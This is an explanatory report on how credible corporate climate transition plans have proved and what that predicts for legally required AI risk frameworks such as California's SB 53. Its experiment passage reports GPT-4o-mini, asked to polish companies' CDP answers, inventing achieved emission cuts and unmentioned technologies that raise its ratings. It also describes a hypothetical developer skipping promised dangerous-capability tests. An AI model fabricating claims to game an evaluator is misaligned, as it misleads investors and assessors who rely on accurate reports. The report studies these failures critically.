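# How credible corporate climate transition plans have been, and what that predicts for compulsory AI risk plans

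## Climate transition plans and the comparison with AI risk plans

A climate transition plan is a company's dated plan for changing its business so that its greenhouse gas emissions fall in line with a climate goal. The goal usually comes from the 2015 Paris Agreement, in which governments agreed to keep global warming well below 2°C and to aim for 1.5°C. Many companies responded by setting a target for a distant year, and investors and regulators then wanted to know how they would meet those targets. CDP, a charity that collects environmental data from companies, reviewed 2025 reports in *Climate Transition Plans*. Of the reporting companies, 32% had a plan, and CDP rated fewer than 1% of the disclosed plans credible.

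The largest AI developers publish similar documents about severe risks from AI models, such as help with building a biological weapon, and the law in several places now requires these documents. Climate plans have a longer history, and outside assessors have studied a great many of them, so they are a useful record of what companies do when asked to write down how they will limit a danger they help to create.

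### What a transition plan contains

Marlow Steel is an invented company that makes 5 million tonnes of steel a year in two blast furnaces. The furnaces burn coal for heat and also use it to strip the oxygen out of iron ore, and both processes release carbon dioxide. Marlow's own sites emit 9 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, and these direct emissions are its Scope 1. Generating the electricity it buys emits another 1 million tonnes, which is Scope 2. Scope 3 covers emissions from suppliers and customers, including the mines that dig the ore and coal, the ships that carry them, and the use of the finished products. Marlow puts its Scope 3 at 3 million tonnes, with less confidence, because it has to estimate what other firms burn.

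Companies also report emissions intensity, or emissions per unit of output. Marlow's Scope 1 and 2 emissions are 10 million tonnes, and it makes 5 million tonnes of steel, so its intensity is 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel. Total emissions can rise while intensity falls. If Marlow cut its intensity by a quarter, to 1.5, but raised output to 7 million tonnes, its emissions would rise from 10 million to 10.5 million tonnes.

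In 2025 Marlow publishes a plan in which it promises to halve its Scope 1 and 2 emissions by 2035, from 10 million tonnes to 5 million, and to reach net zero by 2050. Net zero means that removals of greenhouse gases from the air balance any remaining emissions. Marlow expects to be left with half a million tonnes a year that it cannot avoid, and would have to pay to have the same amount removed.

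Marlow plans to meet its 2035 target mainly by closing a blast furnace in 2032 and making that iron with hydrogen, which removes the oxygen from the ore and produces water instead of carbon dioxide. The switch would cut Scope 1 emissions by 4 million tonnes, and contracts for renewable electricity would eliminate the 1 million tonnes in Scope 2. The board sets aside €3 billion for the work, makes one of its committees responsible and ties part of the chief executive's bonus to the result. Marlow will publish its emissions every year, and an outside auditor will check them.

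Real plans roughly follow this pattern of targets, actions, spending, governance and reporting, though the lists vary. Altiorem's *Assessing the credibility of a company's transition plan*, a summary of guidance for people who assess plans, gives five elements that recur across existing frameworks: ambition, metrics and targets, implementation, engagement and governance. Marlow has so far neglected engagement, which means dealing with the suppliers, customers and governments whose decisions affect its emissions. CDP's 23 indicators likewise include questions on suppliers and policy engagement, as well as on targets, financial planning and verified emissions.

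### Completeness, adequacy and delivery

People who call a plan credible can mean quite different things by it, and much confusion in this field comes from running them together.

A plan is complete if it discloses every element that an assessor asks for. Marlow's plan passes if a reader can find its emissions in all three scopes, its dated targets, the furnace replacement, the €3 billion and the responsible committee. An assessor can check all this at a desk with a list. But the plan would be just as complete if it promised, in the same detail, to cut emissions by 10% by 2035 through better tuning of Marlow's existing furnaces.

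It would fail on adequacy, which is whether the targets and spending, if Marlow carried them out, would be enough to meet the climate goal. Assessors measure this against a 1.5°C pathway, a modelled course of falling emissions consistent with limiting warming to 1.5°C, preferably one for the steel industry. Suppose such a pathway has steelmakers halving their emissions by 2035 (an invented figure). Marlow's original plan keeps pace with it, but the 10% plan does not. Too little funding can also make a plan inadequate. If Marlow promised to halve its emissions but set aside only €200 million, it could design a hydrogen plant but not build one. The guidance that Altiorem summarises treats compliance with disclosure standards as a starting point that does not establish credibility, and encourages assessors to compare a company's proposed investments with what its sector needs.

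Delivery means that the company does what the plan says and its emissions fall as promised. Nobody can know in 2025 whether that will happen. In 2032 Marlow may find that hydrogen costs twice what it had assumed, and reline the old blast furnace to run for another fifteen years. Its emissions would then stay at about 9 million tonnes, even though its plan was complete and adequate when published. If Marlow had instead promised a 10% cut, it could meet that target on time, truthfully report a success, and still emit far more than the pathway allows.

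### Greenwashing, safety-washing and honest failure

Greenwashing means making a company, product or plan look better for the environment than the facts support. Identifying it requires comparing what the company said with what was true when it said it. Marlow is greenwashing if it advertises that it is "building the hydrogen plant" when it has ordered nothing and has no site, whatever happens to its emissions later.

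A company given this label may still do some good. The Effective Altruism Forum post *beware safety washing* recounts the standard origin story of greenwashing, in which hotels asked guests to reuse their towels for the sake of the environment and saved money on laundry. Those requests may well save some water, but they give a misleading impression of the hotels' priorities.

An honest plan that fails is different because the statements in it were true. The company meant to act, had the money and disclosed the risks, but something went wrong anyway. The cause may lie outside the company. In *A framework for assessing and managing dependencies in corporate transition plans*, Rose, Shrimali and Halttunen (2025) call the factors a company relies on to carry out its plan "dependencies". Low-carbon steelmaking, one of their examples, can require clean hydrogen, storage for captured carbon dioxide,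 high-grade iron ore and technology that is not yet mature. Governments can also delay a plan. Origin Energy postponed closing Eraring, Australia's largest coal-fired power station, by two years after the New South Wales government raised concerns about energy supply.

Rose and colleagues propose that companies quantify the risk from each dependency by multiplying the planned emission reduction that relies on it by the probability that the dependency prevents that reduction. Marlow's hydrogen plant accounts for 4 million tonnes a year. If the company sees a 25% chance that the hydrogen will not arrive, the risk is 1 million tonnes a year, which it could publish beside its target. A company that had done so would be in a much better position to say in 2032 that it had failed honestly. Companies could also use the idea as an excuse to avoid decisive action, as two of the experts the researchers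 interviewed warned.

A company that falls behind on a sincere plan can still greenwash later by misreporting its progress. Marlow would be doing this if its hydrogen supplier went bankrupt in 2031 and it still claimed on its website in 2033 to be "on track".

Safety-washing, the equivalent in AI, means making an AI company, model or plan look safer than the facts support. Scholl (2022) proposed the word, by analogy with greenwashing, in *Safetywashing*, a short post on the forum LessWrong. He opened with the example of a two-acre butterfly preserve owned by the oil company Chevron. The company, he wrote, spent little on the butterflies and many millions advertising them on television, though he added that his source was hostile to Chevron and the claim might mislead. He expected more projects to be misleadingly presented as contributions to AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act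 as people intend, as the field drew more money and attention. One reader replied that people working on AI ethics were already using the word in 2018. The Effective Altruism Forum post appeared some months after Scholl's and listed forms that the practice might take, such as setting up a safety team, featuring it in the media and giving it little power.

The distinction between washing and honest failure also applies to AI risk plans. A developer is safety-washing if it claims to test every model for dangerous abilities before release but skips the tests when a launch date is close. It is an honest failure if the developer runs the tests it described, reports the results with their limits, and learns a year later that its model could do something the tests had missed.

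A commenter on *beware safety washing* objected to the climate analogy because anyone can look at a company's carbon emissions, but nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety. The commenter worried that the term may end up being used to attack people who favour a different approach. The post's author half agreed, but doubted that the right answers on climate are as clear as the commenter implied. The objection is strong when it comes to whether a plan is adequate, since experts do disagree about which tests and safeguards are enough. It applies much less to whether a developer ran the tests it promised, which is a question of fact.

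### AI risk plans

An AI risk plan is a published document in which a developer explains how it will identify, test for and limit severe risks from its AI models. Companies often call it a frontier safety framework, where "frontier" means the most capable models. In a typical plan, the developer names the model abilities that would concern it, sets thresholds for them, and describes how it will test for them and which safeguards it will apply if a model crosses a threshold.

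California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) gives a good idea of what such a framework contains. The text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in the AGORA database of AI legislation, requires a developer of frontier models with more than $500 million in annual revenue to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework. It must cover ten topics, including risk thresholds, safeguards, outside assessors, protecting the model against theft, responding to safety incidents and the risks of using models inside the company. Several of these have counterparts in Marlow Steel's plan. A threshold partly serves the purpose of a target, safeguards resemble the furnace replacement, and both documents cover governance, but none of the ten topics corresponds to Marlow's €3 billion.

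Climate transition plans and AI risk plans are comparable because in both cases a company writes its own plan for a risk that falls mostly on others. Marlow's emissions warm the whole planet, and its owners bear a small fraction of the damage. SB 53 concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Most of those people would presumably not be the developer's shareholders, yet the developer chooses its own thresholds and safeguards. An analysis for a committee of the California State Assembly called the bill's approach "very light-touch".

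Lawmakers had reasons for leaving so much to the companies. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, points out that AI companies hold much of the relevant expertise, and that rules written too early may lock in measures that do not work. It says SB 53 relies on developers to design their own practices and disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies the means to verify their claims. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, similarly argues that compulsory transparency is the right place to start when a technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. The opposing worry is that a company that writes its own plan can write an easy one, since it is easier to advertise good practice than to follow it.

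Legislators foresaw some of this. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about a large developer's compliance with its own framework, but exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. That exemption roughly separates honest failure from safety-washing. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act contains the same ban and exemption. Under the text on the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* page, a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework also faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

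SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026 (National Law Review, *California Enacts SB 53*, 2025), and the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). In the European Union, regulators have been able to enforce the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, and developers can meet those duties by signing a code of practice or in some other way (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

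AI risk plans, like climate plans, began as a voluntary practice, but legislators made them compulsory within a few years. Climate law has developed less steadily, and the EU dropped a duty on large companies to adopt a transition plan before it applied. Most of the climate evidence therefore comes from companies that chose to publish, whereas California now requires the largest AI developers to do so. A sceptic might predict that compulsory AI risk plans will become safety-washing, with companies publishing fuller documents and carrying on as before. Does the climate record support that forecast?

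## How assessors check whether a plan is complete

Most of the evidence on transition plans concerns completeness, because checking a plan against a list is far easier than modelling how fast a whole industry could cut its emissions, or waiting ten years to see what a company does. Assessors have checked thousands of companies this way. The results look very poor, but how poor depends a good deal on how the assessor combines the checked items into a score.

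### Counting the answers

CDP uses a questionnaire that companies answer voluntarily, often under pressure from shareholders. The questionnaire covers far more than transition plans, and CDP picks out 23 key indicators of a plan from it. Four deal with emissions and their verification, three with governance, three with targets, and three with suppliers and low-carbon projects. The rest cover risks and opportunities, strategy, financial planning, policy engagement and scenario analysis, in which a company works out how its business would fare under different climate policies or degrees of warming.

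CDP then counts how many of the 23 a company has disclosed against. Up to seven is "few", eight to 15 is "some" and 16 to 22 is "many". CDP calls a plan credible only if the company has disclosed against all 23. Marlow Steel, which has neglected its suppliers and its dealings with governments, might disclose against 19 or 20. CDP would put it in the same band as a company with 16 and would not call its plan credible.

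Very few companies pass. Reggiori Wilkes reported in *Fewer than one in 200 companies have credible climate plans, says CDP*, a Reuters story on the 2022 data, that 81 of 18,600 companies, or 0.4%, had disclosed against all 21 indicators used at the time. CDP said the number had fallen from 135 a year earlier because it had made its standard stricter. CDP's 2025 figure of fewer than 1% is a share of the companies that disclosed a plan, while the 2022 figure is a share of all companies that sent in data. Only 32% of companies had a plan in 2025, so the pass rate among all companies was below about 0.3%, which is, if anything, lower than in 2022.

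Companies' plans have not necessarily got worse. By 2025 they had to satisfy two more indicators, and the mix of respondents had also changed. The number of respondents had grown to 23,000 by 2023, according to *Judging It, Washing It* (Chuang, Chuang and colleagues, 2025). Since 2024 smaller companies have had a simpler questionnaire, which almost 11,000 of them used in 2025 (CDP, *From Preparation to Progress*, 2026). Japan led in both years, with 16 companies passing on the 2022 data and 17 in 2025.

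In 2025, more than half of disclosures covered seven or fewer of CDP's indicators. The 47% that reached at least eight was the highest share since CDP began these assessments, and 15% of all disclosures reached at least 16. Disclosure on financial planning, which shows whether a company has budgeted for the rest of its plan, rose quickly, from 5% in 2023 to 17% in 2025, but supplier engagement stayed low.

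Net Zero Tracker, a research project, follows 1,957 large listed companies. Its *Net Zero Stocktake 2026* (2026) found that 1,246 of them had a net zero target. Of those, 78% had an implementation plan, up from 69% a year earlier, but only 11% met all seven of the tracker's minimum criteria for integrity, up from 7%. The tracker's summary does not list the seven criteria. EHS Today's *Net Zero Commitments Continue* (2026) indicates that the stocktake's subjects include interim targets, reduction plans, emissions in the value chain and the use of carbon credits (payments for emission cuts or removals elsewhere).

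Net Zero Tracker's 78% and CDP's 32% can both be right, because they cover different groups of companies. The 78% is a share of large listed companies that had already set a net zero target. The share with a plan falls to about 50% when it is taken over all the companies Net Zero Tracker tracks, and many of the companies that report to CDP are much smaller.

### The arithmetic of all-or-nothing rules

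CDP and Net Zero Tracker both get their most quoted figures from a rule under which one missing item sinks the whole plan. Such a rule produces tiny pass rates even when companies do most of what it demands. Suppose that every company has an 80% chance of meeting each of 23 indicators, and that meeting one makes it no more or less likely to meet another. Its chance of meeting all of them is 0.8 multiplied by itself until there are 23 factors:

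0.8²³ ≈ 0.006, or 0.6%

The average company in this example meets more than 18 of the 23 indicators, yet an assessor could truthfully report that fewer than 1% of companies have a credible plan. The length of the list strongly affects this percentage, as the same calculation with other values shows.

| Chance of meeting each criterion | Chance of meeting all 7 | Chance of meeting all 23 |
|---|---|---|
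| 70% | 8% | 0.03% |
| 80% | 21% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 48% | 9% |
| 95% | 70% | 31% |

Pass rates can also make small changes in conduct look large. The share meeting all seven of Net Zero Tracker's criteria rose by more than half in a year, from 7% to 11%. If the criteria were independent and equally hard, the chance of meeting each one would only have had to rise from about 68% to 73%.

In practice, a company's results on different indicators are correlated, because a company with a competent climate team tends to answer many questions well, while one without such a team leaves many blank. This correlation raises the pass rate. If 80% of companies met every indicator and the other 20% met none, the average would be the same as in the example above, but the pass rate would be 80% instead of 0.6%. The pass rate alone is therefore a poor measure of how good the typical plan is.

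CDP's bands, which group disclosures by how many indicators they meet, show that the typical plan has large gaps. The "fewer than 1%" headline still makes the typical plan sound further from complete than it is. In the 80% example, about 93% of companies would meet at least 16 indicators. In CDP's data, 15% of disclosures did. Even if all of those came from companies with plans, fewer than half of the companies with plans would have met at least 16.

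CDP is much more generous when it uses a different rule. Its A List goes to the companies with the highest overall scores on a long questionnaire. *Small group taking the lead on environmental stewardship* (Sustainability Online, 2026) reports that 6% of assessed companies made the 2026 list. The list rewards environmental reporting and action in general, so a company on it does not necessarily have a complete transition plan.

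Holder (2026) reports in *CDP formally splits into separate charitable and commercial entities* that CDP completed its conversion from a charity into a for-profit company in December 2026 and handed its charitable work to a new CDP Foundation. The plan results above predate the change. A commercial assessor may be more tempted to grade generously, which gives outsiders another reason to examine the rules behind such grades. A published count of 23 indicators would make generous grading easier to notice.

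### Climbing a ladder

This arithmetic doesn't affect the results for individual indicators, which the Transition Pathway Initiative (TPI) publishes. Large investors set up TPI in 2017, and a research centre at the London School of Economics produces its assessments. TPI gives companies two scores. Carbon Performance compares a company's emissions targets with climate pathways, and Management Quality covers how the company governs its emissions and climate risks.

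*TPI's methodology report* (Jahn, Ingham and Dietz, 2023) sets out the rules for Management Quality. Analysts at FTSE Russell, a data provider owned by the London Stock Exchange Group, use what each company has published to answer up to 23 yes-or-no questions, arranged on six levels. They use only public information, partly to treat companies alike and partly because TPI wants companies to publish more. Each company can review its data and ask for corrections.

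| Level | What TPI looks for |
|---|---|
| 0 | Any acknowledgement that climate change matters to the business |
| 1 | Recognition of climate change as a risk or opportunity; a climate policy |
| 2 | An emissions target, which need not have a number; published Scope 1 and 2 emissions |
| 3 | Board responsibility; a numerical target; Scope 3 reporting; verified emissions; support for climate policy; a process for managing climate risk |
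| 4 | A target more than five years long; a link to executives' pay; climate in the business strategy; scenario planning; an internal carbon price; a list of planned actions |
| 5 | The share of the target that each action will deliver; the role of offsets; an end to investment in carbon-intensive assets; capital spending aligned with climate goals; consistency with trade associations' lobbying |

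A company needs a "Yes" on every question at its level before it can move up. A company "on Level 3" has therefore passed every question on Levels 1 and 2 but has not yet passed at least one on Level 3.

Marlow would get stuck there. It has a responsible board committee, a numerical target, Scope 3 figures and an auditor, but TPI also expects a company to support climate policy by taking a clear public position and belonging to business associations that are in favour. Marlow has done neither. It has worked out that the hydrogen furnace will deliver 4 of the 5 million tonnes it promised to cut, which is the sort of detail TPI looks for on Level 5, but it gets no credit for this because it is stuck on a lower level.

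The policy question holds back most real companies too. Only 27% passed it, according to a commentary by TPI's investor committee (TPI, 2025). The next hardest question on Level 3, on disclosing the most important Scope 3 emissions, had a pass rate of 43%, and at least 60% of companies passed each of the others. No more than 27% of companies could therefore have risen above Level 3, and 24% had. CDP, however, finds that policy engagement is the most common element in credible disclosure, probably because it credits companies for disclosing their engagement with policymakers, while TPI requires evidence that they support climate action.

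The September 2025 report *State of the corporate transition 2025* (Amin, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) assessed 2,000 companies that make up about three-quarters of the world's listed shares by value. More than 95% had a policy commitment to act on climate change (Insurance Journal, 2025). Fewer than 10% met any of the indicators at Level 5, the highest level, according to *Publicly-listed companies lack credible climate transition plans* (TPI Centre, 2025). Only 2% aligned their future capital spending with their long-term goals, and fewer than 1% had committed to phasing out investment in carbon-intensive assets. No company met all five Level 5 criteria, according to *TPI Ltd. Chair's reflection on the State of the Corporate Transition 2025* (Russell, 2025).

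The gap between 95% and 2% arises because some items demand much more of a company than others, not because probabilities are being multiplied. A sustainability department can draft a climate policy in a few weeks without committing the company to much. It cannot promise by itself that the company will stop investing in blast furnaces, because that decision belongs to the board and rules out some ways of making a profit. Low scores on the more demanding items are therefore evidence of what companies are prepared to do, as well as of what they write down.

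They may still overstate the problem somewhat. To pass on capital spending, a company must commit to aligning *all* of it with either its own long-term targets or the 1.5°C goal, and must publish its method for determining alignment. Marlow would fail despite its €3 billion because it has made no promise about money for its other furnace. Some of the 98% presumably also have real low-carbon projects but no company-wide rule. Even so, the investor committee saw no improvement on this indicator between 2023 and 2024.

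TPI also added Level 5 in 2023 and went from 19 indicators to 23, because practices that had once distinguished the leaders had become common (TPI Centre, *Raising the bar*, 2023). It then doubled its coverage by adding 1,002 companies (TPI Centre, *Latest Management Quality Data Doubles Coverage to 2,000 Companies in 24 Sectors*, 2024). The new companies included more small companies and more from emerging markets, and they scored lower. The average still stayed at Level 3 because many of the companies already in the sample had improved.

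In December 2025, TPI Centre's *Publication of updated TPI MQ data and upcoming fivefold expansion in 2026* (2025) reported that the share of companies on Levels 4 and 5 had risen from 24% to 27% in a year, while the share on Levels 0 to 2 had fallen from 22% to 18%. The other 55% were on Level 3, about the same share as the year before. TPI planned to extend its coverage to around 10,000 companies, then postponed the release until later in 2026. It also held a public consultation, from 24 September to 22 October 2026, on changing the Management Quality framework again. Comparisons of the next results with the 2025 figures will have to allow for five times as many companies and possibly different questions.

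### Language models as readers and as writers

People do most of this checking by hand, which is slow, and several research groups have tried using large language models instead. In *Using AI to assess corporate climate transition disclosures*, Colesanti Senni, Schimanski and colleagues (2025) drew up 64 indicators from 28 existing frameworks for transition plans, with advice from more than 50 researchers and practitioners. Their tool searches a company's sustainability report for passages relevant to each indicator and gives them to a version of GPT-4, which returns a yes or no with an explanation and references to the passages.

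The researchers asked 28 experts from regulators, investors, campaign groups and other institutions to check the tool's output. Of these, 81% found that its summaries gave the relevant content correctly, with nothing made up. But 11 of the 28 trusted its responses only partially, and three did not trust them.

Colesanti Senni and colleagues ran the tool on 2022 financial year reports from 143 companies on the list of Climate Action 100+, an investor campaign aimed at the world's largest corporate emitters. The average report disclosed 23 of the 64 indicators and the best disclosed 43, so every company would have failed a test that required all 64.

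The team had sorted the indicators into "talk", meaning targets and general management arrangements, and "walk", meaning specific activities that outsiders can already verify. They concluded that companies disclose more talk than walk. Their lists of the most and least disclosed indicators lean that way but are fairly mixed, since three of the seven most disclosed count as walk, including last year's Scope 1 emissions, and two of the six least disclosed count as talk. One of the least disclosed indicators would also be very hard for any company to satisfy, because it requires comprehensive evidence that the company has "fully and completely" integrated its climate strategy into everything from product development to human resources. Two others concern fossil fuel exploration and supply, which matter little to a carmaker. TPI's 95% and 2% are better evidence of the contrast between words and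 deeds.

Chuang and colleagues studied what happens when companies, as well as assessors, use a language model. They took the answers that 1,416 European companies gave CDP in 2022 about their emissions targets and progress, and had GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, rate each answer from 1 to 5. The ratings separated companies on CDP's A List from the rest reasonably well. The researchers then gave the same model three sets of instructions for greenwashing the answers of 100 companies that were not on the list.

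With no limits on what the model could write, the average rating rose from 2.96 to 3.59. It rose to 3.52 when the model was told not to present plans as completed actions or targets as results, and to 3.20 when the model also had to keep to the original length. These gains are modest on a scale of 1 to 5, but most companies' ratings were close together to begin with. Before the rewriting, the gap between the ordinary companies' ratings and those of the A List companies was 17% of the scale. It fell to 11% with both restrictions, 3% without the length limit, and 2% with no limits.

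One company had written, in broken English, that it aimed to use 25% less refrigerant gas in its coolers. When rewriting with no restrictions, the model added an invented claim that the company had already achieved a 10% reduction. When told to stay accurate, it still added that the company was "implementing advanced energy-efficient technologies", which the company had not mentioned. Because the model did not reliably follow the instruction to be accurate, the 3.52 partly reflects false statements, and the result for rewriting at a fixed length is a better guide to the effect of polish alone.

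The scoring was harder to game when the model chose the better of two answers instead of rating each one. Under the strictest instructions, the average score then rose by only 2.6 points out of 100. The experiment covered just two questions on the CDP form, and the A List is a rough stand-in for a good answer to them. Still, a cheap model had made many of the 100 companies look more like the leaders without any change in their emissions or spending. Companies and assessors now have access to far more capable models, and Chuang and colleagues warned of an arms race between the two groups.

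### Does completeness only measure reporting effort?

Critics of these scores can argue that counting disclosures measures how much effort a company puts into reporting. A big company can hire consultants who know what CDP and TPI look for, while a smaller one may be cutting its emissions faster but have no staff to complete the forms. The low scores of the smaller companies that TPI added are consistent with this argument, although those companies may also have been doing less. Assessors cannot tell which explanation is right from a missing disclosure. Colesanti Senni and colleagues acknowledge that a company that leaves out information might have no developed strategy, or might have one and be reluctant to reveal it.

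TPI's researchers concede much of this. Jahn and colleagues say they score management separately from emissions because research has found no clear-cut relationship between the two, and companies with good systems can have high emissions. They also value better reporting, since investors cannot question a plan they have never seen. They cite some evidence that good carbon management, though apparently unrelated to a company's current emissions, leads to lower emissions later, because well-managed companies are more likely to set demanding targets and meet them. But they add that some of these companies have set no ambitious targets.

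Among the 143 large emitters, companies that disclosed more indicators tended to have lower emissions, both in total and relative to their size, except for total Scope 2 emissions. But a correlation at one point in time cannot show that writing a fuller plan cuts emissions. The researchers point out that cleaner companies have more good results to disclose, and the pattern varied between industries.

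CDP argues in its defence that disclosure creates accountability. In 2023, some companies told CDP that they would have a transition plan within two years. CDP says that, of those that kept reporting, 41% had produced one by 2025 and another 52% said they were still on track. These figures show only that companies that promised a plan often produced the document, and they leave out companies that stopped reporting, which were probably the most likely to have given up.

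The objection seriously weakens high scores as evidence, because a company can meet most of TPI's lower-level criteria, and raise the rating a language model gives it, without spending anything on cutting emissions. It applies much less to low scores on costly items. A company that had committed to stop investing in carbon-intensive assets would have every reason to say so, since investors keep asking, and could do so in a few sentences. A shortage of report writers is therefore not a plausible explanation for why fewer than 1% of 2,000 large companies have publicly made that commitment.

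### Assessing a company that will not cooperate

All the assessors so far depend on companies' own reports, and many companies do not provide them. Kampmann reports in *Don't just take their word for it* that 73% of the US companies CDP asked for a transition plan in 2025 did not provide one. Kampmann and colleagues at the University of Oxford have developed the asset-based planning approach, which starts from physical plants instead, and published it in *Nature Communications*.

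An analyst can estimate Marlow's emissions even if the company doesn't publish them. Public databases of the world's blast furnaces and power stations show that Marlow runs two furnaces and makes 5 million tonnes of steel a year. If furnaces of that type emit 1.8 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel, Marlow's direct emissions should be about 9 million tonnes a year. Because furnaces wear out on a fairly predictable schedule, the analyst can also project emissions for decades ahead, first assuming that Marlow carries on as usual and then, if it has published a plan, including the closure planned for 2032. The difference between the two projections is the emissions the plan would avoid. The analyst can then compare the projected emissions with a carbon budget, the total that the company could emit over the period under a given climate goal.

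The Oxford team tried this on ten electricity companies and ten steelmakers, all among the world's heaviest emitters. Only three, the steelmakers SSAB, POSCO and ThyssenKrupp, had plans broadly compatible with a budget in line with the Paris Agreement. The Italian electricity company Enel planned to emit roughly half of what it otherwise would have, but still exceeded every budget the team tested. The steelmaker ArcelorMittal's plan reduced its projected emissions by just 11%. It intended to build cleaner plants in Europe, but a joint venture in India was adding enough conventional steelmaking to cancel almost all the gains. An assessor with a checklist could easily have credited ArcelorMittal for the European projects and missed the Indian ones.

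These results rest on assumptions that favor the companies. The team took every promise at face value and assumed that steelmakers would have hydrogen made with renewable electricity on commercial terms by 2030. Several steelmakers, including ThyssenKrupp, have retreated from their plans since the team collected its data. The method also covers only direct emissions, so it misses most of the emissions an oil company is responsible for. It suits industries with large fixed plants that are already catalogued. Even there, a standard emission rate will be slightly wrong for any particular furnace.

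A company that dislikes its estimate can publish better, audited figures. Kampmann sees this as the main attraction, because companies can no longer protect themselves by withholding figures. Assessors would still have to agree on the budget. Two of the three steelmakers that passed did so only under the most lenient climate model the team used, and a single global standard may be unfair to companies in countries such as India, which have contributed far less to past emissions.

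## Whether targets are sufficient and backed by spending

Oil and gas companies tend to do fairly well on TPI's Management Quality questions, because regulators watch them closely and they publish a great deal. Their targets are much weaker. Ali Amin, who led TPI's 2025 report on companies, explains in LSE's *Are big companies doing enough to meet climate goals?* (2026) that many of these targets leave out emissions from the use of the companies' products. Suppose 85 of every 100 tonnes of an oil company's emissions come from customers burning its fuel (an invented figure). If the company promises to halve only the other 15 tonnes, it can announce a 50% target and publish every detail of its plan, but its total emissions will fall by only 7.5%.

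### From a carbon budget to a company's score

TPI judges whether companies' targets are adequate by scoring their Carbon Performance. It mostly uses the Sectoral Decarbonisation Approach, a method that CDP, the World Resources Institute and the conservation charity WWF created in 2015. *Carbon Performance assessment of steelmakers* (Dietz, Amin and colleagues, 2024) shows how the method works for steel.

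The method begins with a carbon budget for the whole world, set to keep warming below a chosen level. A model of the economy and energy system divides this budget among industries and years, mainly according to where and when cuts are cheapest. Analysts then divide an industry's modelled emissions by its modelled output to get a benchmark intensity for each year. In the 1.5°C scenario, the world's steelmakers emit 2,083 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2030 and make 2,022 million tonnes of steel:

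2,083 ÷ 2,022 ≈ 1.03 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel

Dietz and colleagues subtract about 4% to exclude hot rolling, a finishing step that many companies leave out of their own figures, and get 0.99. They make the same adjustment for two less demanding scenarios.

| Scenario for steel | 2020 | 2030 | 2040 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Pledges (even chance of holding warming to 2.4°C) | 1.60 | 1.24 | 1.01 | 0.94 |
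| Below 2°C (even chance of 1.7°C) | 1.60 | 1.33 | 0.77 | 0.15 |
| 1.5°C (even chance of 1.4°C by 2100) | 1.60 | 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.12 |

Analysts then plot the company's own path. They calculate its current intensity from its reported emissions and output, and project its future intensity from its targets, assuming it meets them. They compare the two paths in the short term (2027 or 2028), in 2035 and in 2050. For its 2026 assessments, TPI Centre (2026) planned to replace 2028 with 2030 and add 24 chemical companies.

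Marlow Steel emits 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel. If its output stays the same, halving its emissions as promised would bring that down to 1.0 in 2035. This would narrowly meet the Below 2°C benchmark of about 1.05 but fall well short of the 1.5°C benchmark, which is about 0.68 if we take the midpoint between 2030 and 2040. Marlow is cutting at roughly the pace the 1.5°C benchmark requires, since that also falls by nearly half between 2025 and 2035, but it starts with much higher emissions per tonne. It will miss all three benchmarks in 2028 and meet them all in 2050 if it reaches net zero.

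Marlow could fairly object to this comparison, because the benchmark covers both primary steel, which mills like Marlow's make from ore, and secondary steel, which other mills make by melting scrap in electric furnaces. TPI Centre's *Carbon Performance for steel and diversified mining companies now available* (2026) puts the emissions intensity of primary steelmaking at more than four times that of secondary. A combined benchmark is therefore too strict for a company that makes only primary steel and too lenient for one that only melts scrap. TPI Centre now also shows a benchmark for each route, but still assesses companies against the combined one.

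*Assessing corporate emissions reduction targets against national transition plans* (Rose, Rekker and colleagues, 2026) points out that global benchmarks also ignore differences between countries, and examines the electricity strategies of 52 countries as an alternative. A power company whose government plans to burn coal until 2045 might be well ahead of national policy but far behind the global pathway. Comparing the company's target with the national plan helps an investor see how far policy will help or hinder the company. But it can't show that the target is adequate for the climate, because the national plan may itself be too weak. For example, TPI's steel scenario based on national policies has only a 50% chance of holding warming to 2.4°C.

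### Why a target for 2050 is not enough

Global temperature rises in proportion to the total carbon dioxide that people have emitted, so how much a company emits before reaching net zero matters as much as when it gets there. Suppose a benchmark falls in a straight line from 100 in 2020 to 0 in 2050. A company that stays at 100 until 2030 and then falls steadily to 0 in 2050 would reach net zero in the same year but emit a third more in total.

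| Year | Benchmark | Company |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 100 | 100 |
| 2028 | 73 | 100 |
| 2035 | 50 | 75 |
| 2050 | 0 | 0 |
| Total, 2020 to 2050 | 1,500 | 2,000 |

The benchmark falls in a straight line from 100 units of emissions a year to zero over 30 years, for a total of 30 × 100 ÷ 2 = 1,500. The company emits 100 units a year for the first ten years, or 10 × 100 = 1,000, then falls in a straight line to zero over the next twenty, emitting another 20 × 100 ÷ 2 = 1,000. Its total of 2,000 exceeds its budget of 1,500 by a third, but an assessor who looked only at 2050 would call it aligned because it reaches zero at the same time as the benchmark.

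To stay within 1,500, the company could emit only 500 after 2030. If it cut emissions in a straight line, it would have to reach zero by 2040, cutting twice as fast as it plans to. Dietz (2021), in *Interpreting TPI's emissions scenarios and benchmarks*, suggests that investors could ask companies that start late to compensate in this way. He found evidence that car, cement and electricity companies were postponing their cuts.

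TPI adds up emissions intensities, however, so its measure misses emissions growth from higher output. TPI accepts this because comparing total emissions would mostly reflect company size. Whether the extra output does harm depends on who would otherwise have made it. A clean steelmaker that takes customers from a dirty one reduces the industry's emissions, even though its own rise. Dietz concedes that nobody can systematically forecast such shifts in market share, and that judging a company that starts above the benchmark and later drops below it is inexact.

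### What 554 companies' targets add up to

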